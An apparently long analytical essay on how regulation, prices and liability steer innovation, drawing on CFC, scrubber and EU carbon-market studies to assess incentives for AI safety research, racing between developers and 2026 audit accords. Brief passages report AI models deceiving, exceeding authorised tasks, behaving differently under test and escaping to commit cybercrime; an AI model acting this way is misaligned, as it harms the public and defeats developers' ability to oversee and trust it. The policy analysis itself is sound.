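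Replacing CFCs in refrigerators was harder. A few manufacturers began looking for a substitute in the late 1970s and estimated that one would cost two to five times as much as CFCs. They stopped around 1981, when an American government hostile to regulation took office and new rules looked unlikely. In 1985 scientists discovered a large loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998.

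Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, counted the American patents and scientific articles that mention any of 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. She compared them with 28 industrial chemicals that are unrelated to ozone and had followed a similar trend before the Montreal Protocol. Few patents mentioned the substitutes before 1987, and the number was not growing. From 1988 to 1992, the average substitute appeared in 21 more patents a year than the comparison implied, an increase of almost 400 percent over the pre-treaty average of 5.4. This method counts a patent more than once if it mentions several substitutes, as many do. When Dugoua treated the 14 molecules as one, the increase was about 135 percent for patents and 177 percent for articles.

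That is still a large response, but the change in price was also very large. A 1983 estimate suggested that just holding CFC production at its 1980 level would make CFCs 500 to 1,000 percent more expensive. Dugoua divides the growth in patents by these price increases and gets an elasticity of 0.14 to 0.27. Treating the elasticity as an exponent instead gives 0.36 to 0.48. That range is close to the estimates for energy prices, so inventors seem to have responded about as strongly to the treaty as they do to expensive fuel.

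### Were the substitutes already there?

Many people tell the story the other way round, with the alternatives leading to the treaty. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in 2007 that American manufacturers were already moving to safe alternatives, so a treaty suited them. The economist Scott Barrett showed in 1994 that a large group of countries will keep to an agreement only if it costs them little, in which case they would have done most of it anyway. Calel (2020) also says in *Adopt or Innovate* that a competitive replacement existed by the late 1980s, and that the further technical advances that industry needed came from earlier investments.

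Chemists had known this family of molecules for decades, and factories already made two of the 14, though one of those two was too toxic for many uses. Companies still had to find cheap ways to produce the others, test their safety and redesign equipment to work with them.

Dugoua also looked for signs that companies had secretly solved these problems before the treaty. If they had, they should have rushed to patent their inventions in the months after the signing, before a competitor could. Instead, patents rose gradually. DuPont and Allied, the two most active companies, did apply within weeks for some patents that later became influential, so they probably had a head start. But 87 percent of the 566 companies that patented substitutes after 1987 had never patented one before.

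Public alarm is harder to rule out, because scientists traced the Antarctic ozone loss to CFCs in March 1988, just before patenting rose sharply. But Dugoua found a similar increase for substitutes used only in industry, which consumers never see, so customer pressure is unlikely to be the main cause. Companies may still have expected the alarm to bring stricter rules.

The two accounts are compatible. Governments could agree to halve CFC use because recycling and more careful use would achieve much of the cut cheaply, and the chemistry looked promising. They could not agree on a complete ban in 1987, but did so in amendments of 1990 and 1992, after research had lowered the expected cost. The harm led to the research mostly through the treaty, which came 13 years after the first warning.

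### Cheaper scrubbers, then better ones

A scrubber removes sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, from a power station's exhaust. Under the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act, most new coal plants had to install one that removed 90 percent of the sulphur. In 1990 Congress dropped that requirement and created a market in permits. From 1995 the 263 dirtiest plants needed a permit for every ton they emitted and could sell any permits they did not use.

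Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, studied 180 scrubbers and the patents available when each went into service. Of the 41 scrubbers built under the 90 percent rule, 17 percent removed more than 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide, compared with 85 percent of the 26 built after the 1990 law. The table shows what the patents contributed.

| | Patents under mandated scrubbers | Patents under the 1990 law |
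|---|---|---|
| Patents granted per year | 71 | 66 |
| Yearly saving in running costs per scrubber, from one patent | $4,077 | $6,445 |
| Gain in sulphur removed, from one year's patents | 0.02 percentage points | 1.58 percentage points |

Small gains in removal matter more than they seem to. A scrubber that improves from 90 to 95 percent halves the sulphur that escapes.

Under the old rule, a power company gained nothing from a scrubber that removed 95 percent of the pollution, but a cheaper scrubber saved it money every year. Once permits were introduced, each additional ton a company removed meant it needed one fewer permit. Research under the old rule still had value, since a typical patent cost about $1.5 million in research and saved the industry about $6 million. But these savings went to power companies or scrubber makers and did not make the air cleaner.

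Calel cautions against giving the permit market too much credit. The efficiency of newly installed scrubbers fell again after a wave of installations in the mid-1990s, and most improvements in their performance and cost came before trading began. Sulphur patents as a whole declined. Power companies could more easily switch to low-sulphur coal, which railway deregulation had made cheaper to transport, and changing fuel delivered 55 percent of the reductions in 1995. Permits sold for around $100 a ton, far below the early forecasts of $250 to $350. The law also gave extra permits to plants whose equipment removed at least 90 percent of the sulphur, so some of the demand for scrubbers did not come from trading.

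Even with these doubts, the main lesson, that research improves what the rule measures, is convincing. If a law requires AI developers to pass a fixed set of safety tests before they release a system, they have a reason to find cheaper and easier ways to pass, but little reason to make the system safer than the pass mark requires. If they expect regulators to raise the pass mark whenever someone beats it, they may even prefer not to learn how to beat it, which economists call the ratchet effect. Charging developers for each serious failure would reward further improvement, but only in preventing failures that someone detects and traces to them.

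### A low carbon price in Europe

The EU's carbon market works like the sulphur market. Power stations and factories must hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and governments issue fewer permits over time. At its launch, the market covered more than 12,000 sites and about 40 percent of the EU's greenhouse gas emissions.

The European carbon market covers only sites above a certain size, so two similar companies could face different rules if one ran a single large plant and the other ran several small ones. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental policy and directed technological change*, used this difference to match 3,428 regulated companies with unregulated ones that had similar resources and patent histories. From 2005 to 2009, the market raised low-carbon patents among the matched companies by 36 percent. Across all of the roughly 5,500 regulated companies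 in the data, that amounts to a 9 percent increase, or about 183 patents.

Those patents raised the European total by less than 1 percent and explain only about 2 percent of the surge in low-carbon patents after 2005. Even if the carbon market had caused every low-carbon patent from the regulated companies that Calel and Dechezleprêtre could not match, the total would have risen by only 2.3 percent. They also found no clear response among 12,000 other companies that might have supplied or bought the new technology.

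One reason is that regulated companies hold only a small share of low-carbon patents. Another is that the carbon price was low, at about €10 a tonne on average and often close to zero. Calel and Dechezleprêtre calculate that €10 a tonne would raise industrial energy prices by about 5 percent. Based on Popp's elasticity, that should lead to just under 2 percent more patents. The regulated companies' patenting rose by more than that, perhaps because they expected the carbon price to rise.

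Newer studies disagree about whether there was a response and how large it was. Calel found that regulated British companies increased their low-carbon patents and research spending by roughly 20 to 30 percent up to 2012, but some versions of the estimate shrink towards zero. *Innovation under dual policies* (Coria and Jaraitė, 2026) found no increase in green patents among regulated Swedish companies between 2007 and 2018. *The Effect of EU ETS on Firm Productivity and Innovation-related Activity* (Maczulskij, 2026) found that regulated Finnish companies put no more resources into innovation but were more likely to introduce new products and processes. A comparison of 292 European regions by CIRCLE (2026), a Swedish research centre, links a 10 percent stricter carbon market to 0.33 percent more environmental patents after one year and 0.54 percent more after five. That implies an elasticity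 of about 0.05, far below the estimates for energy prices.

Emissions fell much more than these figures suggest. Bogachev and Venmans (2026) compared regulated sites with similar unregulated ones in four countries, and estimated that the market cut industrial emissions by 12 percent in 2008–2012, 18 percent in 2013–2020 and 41 percent in 2021–2023. A rule can greatly reduce harm by getting companies to use existing technology. In the first years, for example, power companies cut emissions mainly by running their gas plants before their coal plants.

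Calel sees the same pattern in earlier American permit markets, including those for sulphur and lead, where companies mostly bought equipment that had matured under older regulations. He suggests that carbon may be different because governments had hardly regulated it before. A rule on AI would probably increase both the use of existing safeguards, which developers could quickly extend to more of their systems, and new research, which would be necessary for dangers that nobody yet knows how to control.

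### Research that starts before the limit applies

Doubt about whether a law will last lowers the value of research that depends on it. If a company thinks a law has a one in ten chance of repeal each year, it should expect about a 35 percent chance that the law will still be in place when a technology that takes ten years to develop is ready. An invention that would earn $100 million under the law is then worth about $35 million to the company, before allowing for technical failure. This doubt lowers the value of long projects the most and hardly affects short ones.

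A credible law can increase research well before its limits apply. The Montreal Protocol gave industry until 1998 to halve CFC use, but patents had already risen clearly by 1989. Dugoua attributes this to the treaty's trade restrictions. Members limited CFC trade with non-members and threatened to ban products made with CFCs, so a manufacturer could expect its foreign competitors to face the same limits. The opposite happened in 1981, when companies abandoned their research programmes after a rule stopped looking likely.

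Expectations seem to matter in the carbon market as well. Calel and Dechezleprêtre cite interviews with nearly 800 European manufacturers showing that companies that expected stricter future limits innovated more. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels research institute, reports that manufacturers respond to the carbon price but want reassurance about how strict the policy will be.

However, companies did not move far ahead of the law in either case. CFC research was flat until governments signed the treaty, whose outcome was uncertain until the last minute. Regulated European companies did not increase their low-carbon patenting in 2003 and 2004, after the EU had adopted its carbon market but before it opened. AI developers may not redirect their research just because they expect a law at some point. A signed law with a distant deadline and a believable penalty is much more likely to make them do so.

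### A price, a ban or a subsidy

A price on the harm rewards every improvement, including those beyond any fixed standard. The Public Policy Bulletin (2026) summarises a study of 6,550 manufacturers in 17 EU economies, in which a typical increase in market-based policy was associated with 33 percent more clean patents, while direct rules had no significant effect. But a price works only if it is high enough to matter and someone can measure the harm. Unlike a tax, a permit market also fixes total pollution, so a better scrubber makes the target cheaper to reach but does not lower total emissions until the government issues fewer permits.

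Banning a product gives its replacement a guaranteed market. Dugoua knows of no programme that subsidised research on CFC substitutes, yet private companies filed 96 percent of the patents on them after 1987. When nobody expects a replacement, a ban means doing without the product, and governments seldom agree to that. Even for CFCs, they started with a 50 percent cut rather than a ban.

A research subsidy lets inventors begin before anyone knows how to measure the harm or replace its source. Coria and Jaraitė found that subsidised Swedish companies filed more green patents and received more citations, especially when the subsidies were large. They detected no additional effect from the carbon market. But more inventive companies may be more likely to apply for subsidies, and matching similar companies can reduce this bias but not remove it. Coria and Jaraitė also cite a study of American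 energy start-ups that largely avoids the problem by comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off for a grant. It too found that grants led to more patents.

A subsidy addresses only one of the two market failures, so governments usually need a price as well. The order may matter. Coria and Jaraitė cite research in favour of starting with subsidies, to bring down the initial cost, and following them with taxes. That order would suit dangers like those AI may pose, where the remedies are immature and nobody can yet set a sensible price.

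### What AI has in common with these cases

Inspectors can measure the sulphur leaving a chimney, and governments can count the CFCs a factory produces, but AI risk has no comparable unit. Regulators can observe proxies, such as test results, reported incidents and the computing power used to train a model. If regulation targeted these, research would go into improving the proxies. A cap on computing power, for instance, would reward developers for building equally dangerous systems with less of it. The cap might still slow them down, but it would give them no reason to study safety.

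Ozone researchers also knew roughly where to look for a substitute, because a good one had to resemble a CFC but contain less chlorine, which left few candidates. Some AI safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with weapons, are at a similar stage, and a strict rule could get developers to refine and use them. But researchers have no such list of candidates for ensuring that a system more capable than its makers does what they intend, so a ban on unsafe systems of that kind would, for some time, ban all of them.

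A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, much as a few chemical companies dominated CFC production, and a regulator can monitor that few. But CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue in 1986, although it supplied half the American market, so DuPont could give them up and remain much the same company. Capable models are an AI developer's main product, so it has far more reason to fight a rule that restricts them.

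The largest difference between CFCs and AI may be enforcement across borders. CFCs, and the refrigerators that contained them, were physical goods that customs officers could stop. A trained AI model is a file, and people abroad can use it over the internet. The advanced chips that developers need are physical goods, so a treaty could restrict their trade, but no agreement on AI has a penalty like the Montreal Protocol's. Developers' voluntary commitments of 2026 may be closer to DuPont's decision to take CFCs out of its spray cans. That decision reduced harm where doing so cost little, but research on the harder substitutes did not grow until the treaty.

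## Which AI harms fall on the firms that direct the research

A handful of companies direct most of the research on highly capable AI. A harm affects what they research only if it hurts their business, which depends largely on who is harmed.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) sorts AI accidents by size and by whether the victims are customers or outsiders. Trout works for a company that insures AI. The table adapts the paper's scheme and examples, but treats catastrophes as a separate class because no company could pay for the worst of them.

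| Who bears the harm | Example | What could make the developer care | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paying customer | A chatbot gives its user bad advice | Lost sales | Customers notice frequent faults but not rare ones |
| An identifiable outsider | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted work | Lawsuits and insurance premiums | Victims often cannot prove which system harmed them |
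| Society at large | A model escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes | Fear of ruin or of new laws | The damage can exceed everything the company owns |

### Harm to the customer

A customer who gets unreliable answers can buy from someone else, so this kind of harm works much like a fuel bill. Language models sometimes present invented claims as fact, and Trout suspects that this slows their adoption in high-stakes work such as core banking. A developer that solved the problem would win a lot of business, so developers work on it without any law requiring it.

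Some alignment research also makes products sell. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It helps the model do what users want and refuse to assist with misconduct, and Trout notes that it remains central to the most capable systems. AI agents may increase the reward for such work, because businesses will pay more for agents they can monitor and stop. This kind of safety research pays for itself, and it should grow as agents become more capable.

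Many customers, however, are businesses that build their own products on someone else's model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, follows the signal through such a supply chain. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer their customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a fine. The provider loses nothing directly. Events then unfold in four steps:

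1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect and train on.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each agency decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

An agency's cost for each unit it sells, including the cost of accidents, is

cost = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the provider's safety data, k is the agency's own, and a is the cost that would remain after perfect training. The number b measures how much imperfect training costs the agency, and β measures how quickly more data reduces that cost. The number ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's data fits the agency's work less well than its own data does. If ρ is 0.5, then 10,000 of the provider's examples are as useful as 100 of the agency's own.

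Suppose five agencies sell fairly similar holidays (0.5 on Tsoy's similarity scale of 0 to 1). An agency that makes its chatbot safer lowers its costs and takes business from the others. For every dollar the industry gains from the improvement, that agency gains $2.33 and its four rivals together lose $1.33. Each agency therefore spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, aiming for about 53 percent more safety training when β is 1. That is still too little if customers' gains from cheaper holidays also count, but with eight agencies it would be too much even by that standard.

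The provider has the opposite problem. Its training helps all five agencies, but it pays for the training before negotiating fees, and each agency hands over only part of its gain. If the provider gets half of the gain through a flat subscription, ρ is 0.5, and the agencies still add their own data, the provider does only about a quarter of the safety training that would maximise the industry's profit. The agencies would be better off jointly paying it to do more, but they bargain one at a time.

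In this case the chatbots are just as safe despite the provider's neglect, because each agency has a target for total safety and adds whatever the provider left out. But five firms separately pay for work that one could have done for all of them.

Tsoy's results are theoretical, and nobody has measured the values that would show how large these effects are. The model covers only relatively minor failures that become steadily rarer with more training data, and it assumes that agencies know what those failures cost them. It leaves out catastrophic risk and gives the provider no reason to prevent a disaster that hits people outside the supply chain. The model therefore supports expecting customers to pay for reliable chatbots, but not expecting the same market to prevent a catastrophe.

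### Harm to outsiders

A writer whose work turns up in a model's answers cannot punish the developer by changing supplier, but she can sue for copyright infringement. Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe have promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over their AI products, so they pay even if the writer sues a customer instead. This gives them a reason to study how to keep models from copying.

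Whether the law holds a model's provider or its user liable may matter less than it seems. In Tsoy's model, moving existing liability from the firms using the model to the provider leaves total spending on safety unchanged, because the provider raises its fees. New liability increases safety if training can prevent the accidents. If it cannot, the extra cost shrinks the business and leaves less reason to invest in it.

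A victim must be able to show what happened to hold a developer liable. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent message will rarely know whether a model wrote it, or which one. Trout expects that developers would escape liability for many harms that arise when large numbers of AI agents interact, because nobody could establish which agent caused the damage.

Insurance can weaken the signal further. Brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most AI failures seen up to 2025, such as false information and copyright violations. A developer has less reason to be careful if its premium stays the same however careful it is, a problem economists call moral hazard. But an insurer can strengthen the signal by inspecting customers and charging careless ones more, because the developer then pays for a risk before any accident happens. American car insurers also jointly fund an institute that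 develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash.

It is uncertain whether AI insurers will do the same. Some have started to exclude AI from their policies as losses have grown. When a policy excludes AI, the developer bears the cost if the victim wins in court, and otherwise the victim does.

### Damage beyond what a company owns

Even a court that worked perfectly could take only what a company has. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $10 billion, so at least 90 percent of the expected harm gives it no financial incentive to reduce the risk. Courts could not award any damages after a disaster that killed everyone.

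Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when it owns too little to compensate its victims. Trout expected judgment-proof developers to be the main problem with AI liability but concluded otherwise. In 2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each have survived a $20 billion bill, though many smaller developers could not. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions. A $20 billion accident should therefore worry developers more than liability scholars once assumed, but their wealth would still cover only a fraction of the damage in the worst cases.

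Trout chose $20 billion because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so they would not cover many of the catastrophes that people fear from AI. Developers' premiums therefore barely reflect these risks. This fits Bengio and colleagues' judgment that developers bear only some of the potential cost.

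Developers have another reason to neglect the research that might prevent a catastrophe. Refining a known technique, such as training on human feedback, improves the next product. Exploratory research, such as a search for designs that are safe by construction, costs a lot up front and may fail, and rivals can copy the result if it succeeds. Trout therefore strongly suspects that developers do too little of it, for the same reasons that companies in other industries neglect basic research.

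The direct evidence for this is suggestive but thin. OpenAI disbanded its only team working on how to control future superhuman systems, and journalists have reported that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release. In a survey that Trout cites, 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted society to give safety research higher priority. A smaller share wanted "much more" when the survey's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, which suggests the experts were most concerned about catastrophic risks. However, the survey covers opinions about priorities and doesn't measure what companies spend.

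Trout proposes requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single insurer that they jointly own. That insurer would keep most of the benefit of any safety research it funded, since it would cover all the companies that might copy the results. Trout admits that the insurer would not fund entirely new ways to build AI that had no bearing on its customers' current products. This excludes the research that could replace dangerous systems rather than make them somewhat safer.

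### Racing with everything at stake

Even without legal liability, a developer has a stake in avoiding catastrophe, because a large enough disaster would destroy the company and perhaps kill the people who run it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing developers, all of which are wiped out if any one of them causes a catastrophe. Each chooses how much of its computing power to devote to capability research, and arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize.

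Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce future danger before a company accepts the delay. If all three companies delay together, a reduction of 0.25 points on Gan's scale of accumulated danger is enough, because they lose only a month's return on their profits. A company that delays alone removes only its own third of the danger, so the reduction would have to be 0.75 points. The risk of losing the prize to a rival raises that figure to 8.3 points.

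| | Computing power for capability research | Time to AI that surpasses top experts | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race for the prize | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They compete, but speed does not help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The second row supports the view that developers' interest in their own survival would restrain them. Without a reward for speed, the companies would nearly stop capability research voluntarily, even though each counts only a third of the danger. In the first row, they are just as exposed to catastrophe, but the reward for speed outweighs their concern about it.

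Gan takes the 75 percent probability of catastrophe in a race as given and sets the reward for speed at whatever level would make the companies devote half their computing power to capability research. The model therefore shows how large the reward must be for companies to race despite such a danger, not how large it is in reality. If the probability of catastrophe in a race is 25 percent, fear restrains the companies less, and they would put 5.2 percent of their computing power into capability research even without a reward for speed. The common rule also maximises the companies' joint interests, so it leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

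Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. With more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number, firms in the model keep racing even when they expect success to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

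The two models differ on how much one company can achieve alone. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that if one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, when one company cuts capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule achieves. That would still be worth having, but the company that makes the cut gives up much of its chance at the prize.

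### Staff, reputation and the "Race to the Top"

Companies compete for researchers as well as customers, and some researchers care a great deal about safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice soon afterward. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

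Most companies have less reason to fund research when knowledge spillovers let rivals copy their discoveries. But Amodei wants rivals to copy Anthropic's safety techniques, because that lowers the risk from every company's models. A developer whose leaders care about the total risk could therefore fund safety research that would never pay for itself.

Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and nobody has independently measured the effect. He concedes that commercial pressure for a race to the bottom is "very real" and that his strategy works better for a company in the lead, although taking the lead speeds up the whole field.

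AI researchers can put pressure on their employers, because California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and a developer is worth much less without its researchers. In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. They were protesting against the removal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, so the episode shows that staff have leverage but does not show that they will use it for safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and has since given talks to current employees, told Mills that the companies continually discuss internally whether they should stop, but so far he has not described a change in what they research.

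Developers also share a reputation. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear companies realised that one operator's mistake could ruin them all. They set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and its findings now affect what they pay for insurance. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of self-regulation and expects a comparable AI disaster to harm the whole AI industry. Developers who foresee this have a reason to care about their rivals' safety too. However, the nuclear companies acted only after the accident, and government regulators who could revoke a licence backed the institute.

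### Three decisions in 2026

OpenAI gave the clearest sign that safety tests can affect a leading developer's plans. In September 2026 it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, with faults that included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

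The decision shows that a bad test result can reach the people in charge and stop a product before it harms anyone. The delay must also have hurt OpenAI commercially, since it gave rivals time to win customers. But a business would not want an agent that deceives it or exceeds its instructions, so commercial caution could explain the decision just as well as concern for society. OpenAI also set the standard itself and could lower it. The episode does not show whether the company moved researchers or computing power to safety afterwards. By mid-November Epoch AI, a research group, had already tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

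Several companies added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025, which is better evidence of concern for outsiders. Customers had little reason to ask for these safeguards. Developers responded to a danger that their customers did not bear, though fear of liability, new laws or public outrage may have contributed.

In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. Critics later cited this in a statement calling the company unsafe, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. Others have little reason to rely on a commitment that a company can withdraw. The decision fits Gan's result that companies would not keep a voluntary promise to go slowly, because each gains by speeding up again. It does not show that Anthropic reduced its safety research, though. A company may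 also drop such a commitment because it concludes that pausing alone would achieve little and that the same effort would do more good elsewhere.

In November Amodei, the head of a leading developer, called for laws covering risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and the overall pace of development. He presumably does not expect the market to be enough, but his request alone does not prove him right. Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may favour common rules out of self-interest, since these relieve the pressure to give up safety to keep up with rivals. Rules can also suit large companies because smaller competitors find them harder to afford.

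*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Charter, in which the company expresses concern about a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". Developers therefore saw the problem long before 2026 but have still raced each other.

### Auditors as a new signal

On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promises internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies will hire the auditors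 by 31 December and that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

An audit could alert a developer's board to a danger that has not yet harmed a customer and that the board might never learn about from the market. A written finding from an outsider is harder to ignore, and directors who ignored it might have trouble defending themselves in court after an accident. If auditors published their findings, insurers could use them to set premiums, and investors and job applicants could use them to compare companies.

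However, the accord does not require publication, and Gan notes that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. The companies are also due to hire their auditors before the January deadline for the standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai has an interest in the answer, as the head of a company that sells AI audits, but the concern is reasonable. Mills reports that some people already distrust AI evaluators because they have close ties to the industry and share its investors and funders.

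In Gan's model, if the accord's audits worked well enough that every developer raised the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. It would fall further if developers did not respond to the added safety by racing faster.

For everyday failures, however, forcing the provider to do more safety training does not raise total safety at first in Tsoy's model, because the travel agencies do correspondingly less of their own. Total safety rises only once the provider does more than the total amount the agencies wanted. Either way, the audits can be judged by whether a bad finding delays a release or changes a research budget.

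### Reading a risk that has no price

Developers have to estimate the harm an AI catastrophe would cause, whereas drivers can read the price of petrol from the road. The most direct evidence comes from testing their models before release.

Tests work best for failures that happen often. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in a million tasks. A developer that runs 10,000 tests has a 99 percent chance of seeing no such failure. If customers then give the model 100 million tasks a day, it will cause serious harm about 100 times a day. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a million, the developer needs about three million tests without a failure. This assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, an assumption that Bengio and colleagues warn is becoming less reliable.

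Developers can deliberately search for rare failures, for example by giving a model tempting opportunities to deceive its users. They can also study near misses, such as when an agent exceeds its instructions but does no damage. These methods show how a system can fail, but not how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

Experts have estimated the risk, but their estimates differ widely. Gan cites 75 percent from the AI Futures Project for a catastrophe during a fast takeoff, 25 percent from another group of forecasters for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and medians of 5 to 10 percent from surveys of AI researchers. These figures partly describe different events, but a developer that wants to justify its current research budget can still find an estimate that does so.

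An insurer would base a developer's premium on such estimates. For $20 billion of cover, it would have to charge at least $20 million a year if it put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent, and at least $2 billion if it put the chance at 10 percent. The premium would reflect the insurer's judgment rather than a known cost, but the insurer would lose money if it guessed too low. The developer could lower its premium by convincing the insurer that its systems had become safer, which would reward safety research before any disaster.

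Trout has proposed that governments insure developers against damage that no private insurer could cover and charge them a premium, which would work like a tax on risk. A developer whose AI had a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing $10 trillion in damage would pay $10 billion a year. If officials believed the chance was 1 percent, they would charge $100 billion, so the premium would depend on whose forecast the government accepted.

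## How AI safety research has grown beside capability

Nobody has put a reliable price on the danger from AI, but safety research has grown anyway. Its measured growth rate depends on whether one counts papers, people or computing power, and on which work is classed as safety research.

### Two counts of papers

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, looked for safety research among the 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. They counted a paper as safety research only if it was mainly about aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems, to guard against dangers such as misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. They used a language model to assess each title and abstract, and a second round removed papers in which safety was only a side issue.

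| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

On average the number of safety papers doubled every year, while the conferences as a whole grew by about 24 percent a year.

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, found a higher share but much slower growth. They counted about 600 safety papers in 2022 (9 percent of the total) and more than 2,000 in 2025 (12 percent). They searched titles and abstracts from a similar set of conferences for words such as "harm", "risk" and "jailbreak" (a trick that gets a model to ignore its rules), and for terms from topics including fairness, hate speech and factual accuracy. They had too many papers to check the results by hand, but they considered the method good enough to show general trends.

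Most of the gap comes from different definitions of safety. There was already a lot of research on fairness and factual accuracy in 2022, so the wider count starts high and grows slowly. Silva and Oduro put research on discrimination and privacy in a separate ethics category, and general work on making models reliable in another. When they tested their method on 1,882 papers that an earlier study had classed as safety under a wide definition, it put only 27 percent in safety, 31 percent in reliability and most of the rest in general machine learning.

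The narrow count is closer to the dangers that worry people most, but part of its growth may come from how it defines safety research. Papers on fooling image classifiers are classed as reliability research, while papers on fooling language models are classed as safety research. A researcher who studied the first problem in 2020 and the second in 2025 would therefore be newly counted as working on safety, despite studying a similar question.

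Safety research, broadly defined, took up a larger share of all AI papers but fell behind research on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images and causes most of the concern. In Chalkidis and Søgaard's data, generative AI papers rose from about 900 in 2022 to about 9,000 in 2025, while the number of safety papers for every 100 generative AI papers fell from about 67 to about 22. The ratio is rough, since some safety papers deal with other kinds of AI.

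### More papers than full-time researchers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that technical AI safety had about 600 full-time-equivalent workers in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. AI policy, governance and advocacy had another 500, up from 100.

McAleese listed organisations and estimated the size of each from its website, its employees' LinkedIn profiles and its published work. The list gives Anthropic 40 technical safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. Some readers were surprised by these figures and thought them too low. The list covers only teams that work on safety full time, so it leaves out employees who do so occasionally. One commenter noticed that McAleese's revisions had consistently raised the estimates for past years, and inferred that the true number of people might be 50 to 100 percent higher than the current estimate, or 900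 to 1,200.

The growth rate is also uncertain. McAleese fitted a curve to the years since 2010 and got 21 percent a year. But the method assumes that each organisation has always had its present size, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. This overstates the early numbers and understates growth. The doubling between 2022 and 2025 implies 26 percent a year, but the 2025 count covers a longer list of organisations, which may overstate growth. Another commenter put growth in capability researchers at 30 to 40 percent a year. If capability staff grow by 35 percent a year and safety staff by 21 percent, the number of safety researchers per capability researcher falls by 28 percent in three years.

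The conferences accepted 1,282 safety papers in 2025 under the narrow definition, about two for each person on McAleese's technical list. AI papers usually have several authors, so many of these authors must not be on the list. They are probably university researchers who also work on other things. In clean energy, by contrast, Dugoua and Gerarden found that experienced specialists supplied most of the extra patents when gas became more expensive. AI safety seems easier for newcomers to enter, which lets the field respond quickly, but they may also leave quickly if another topic becomes more attractive.

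### One week of computing power

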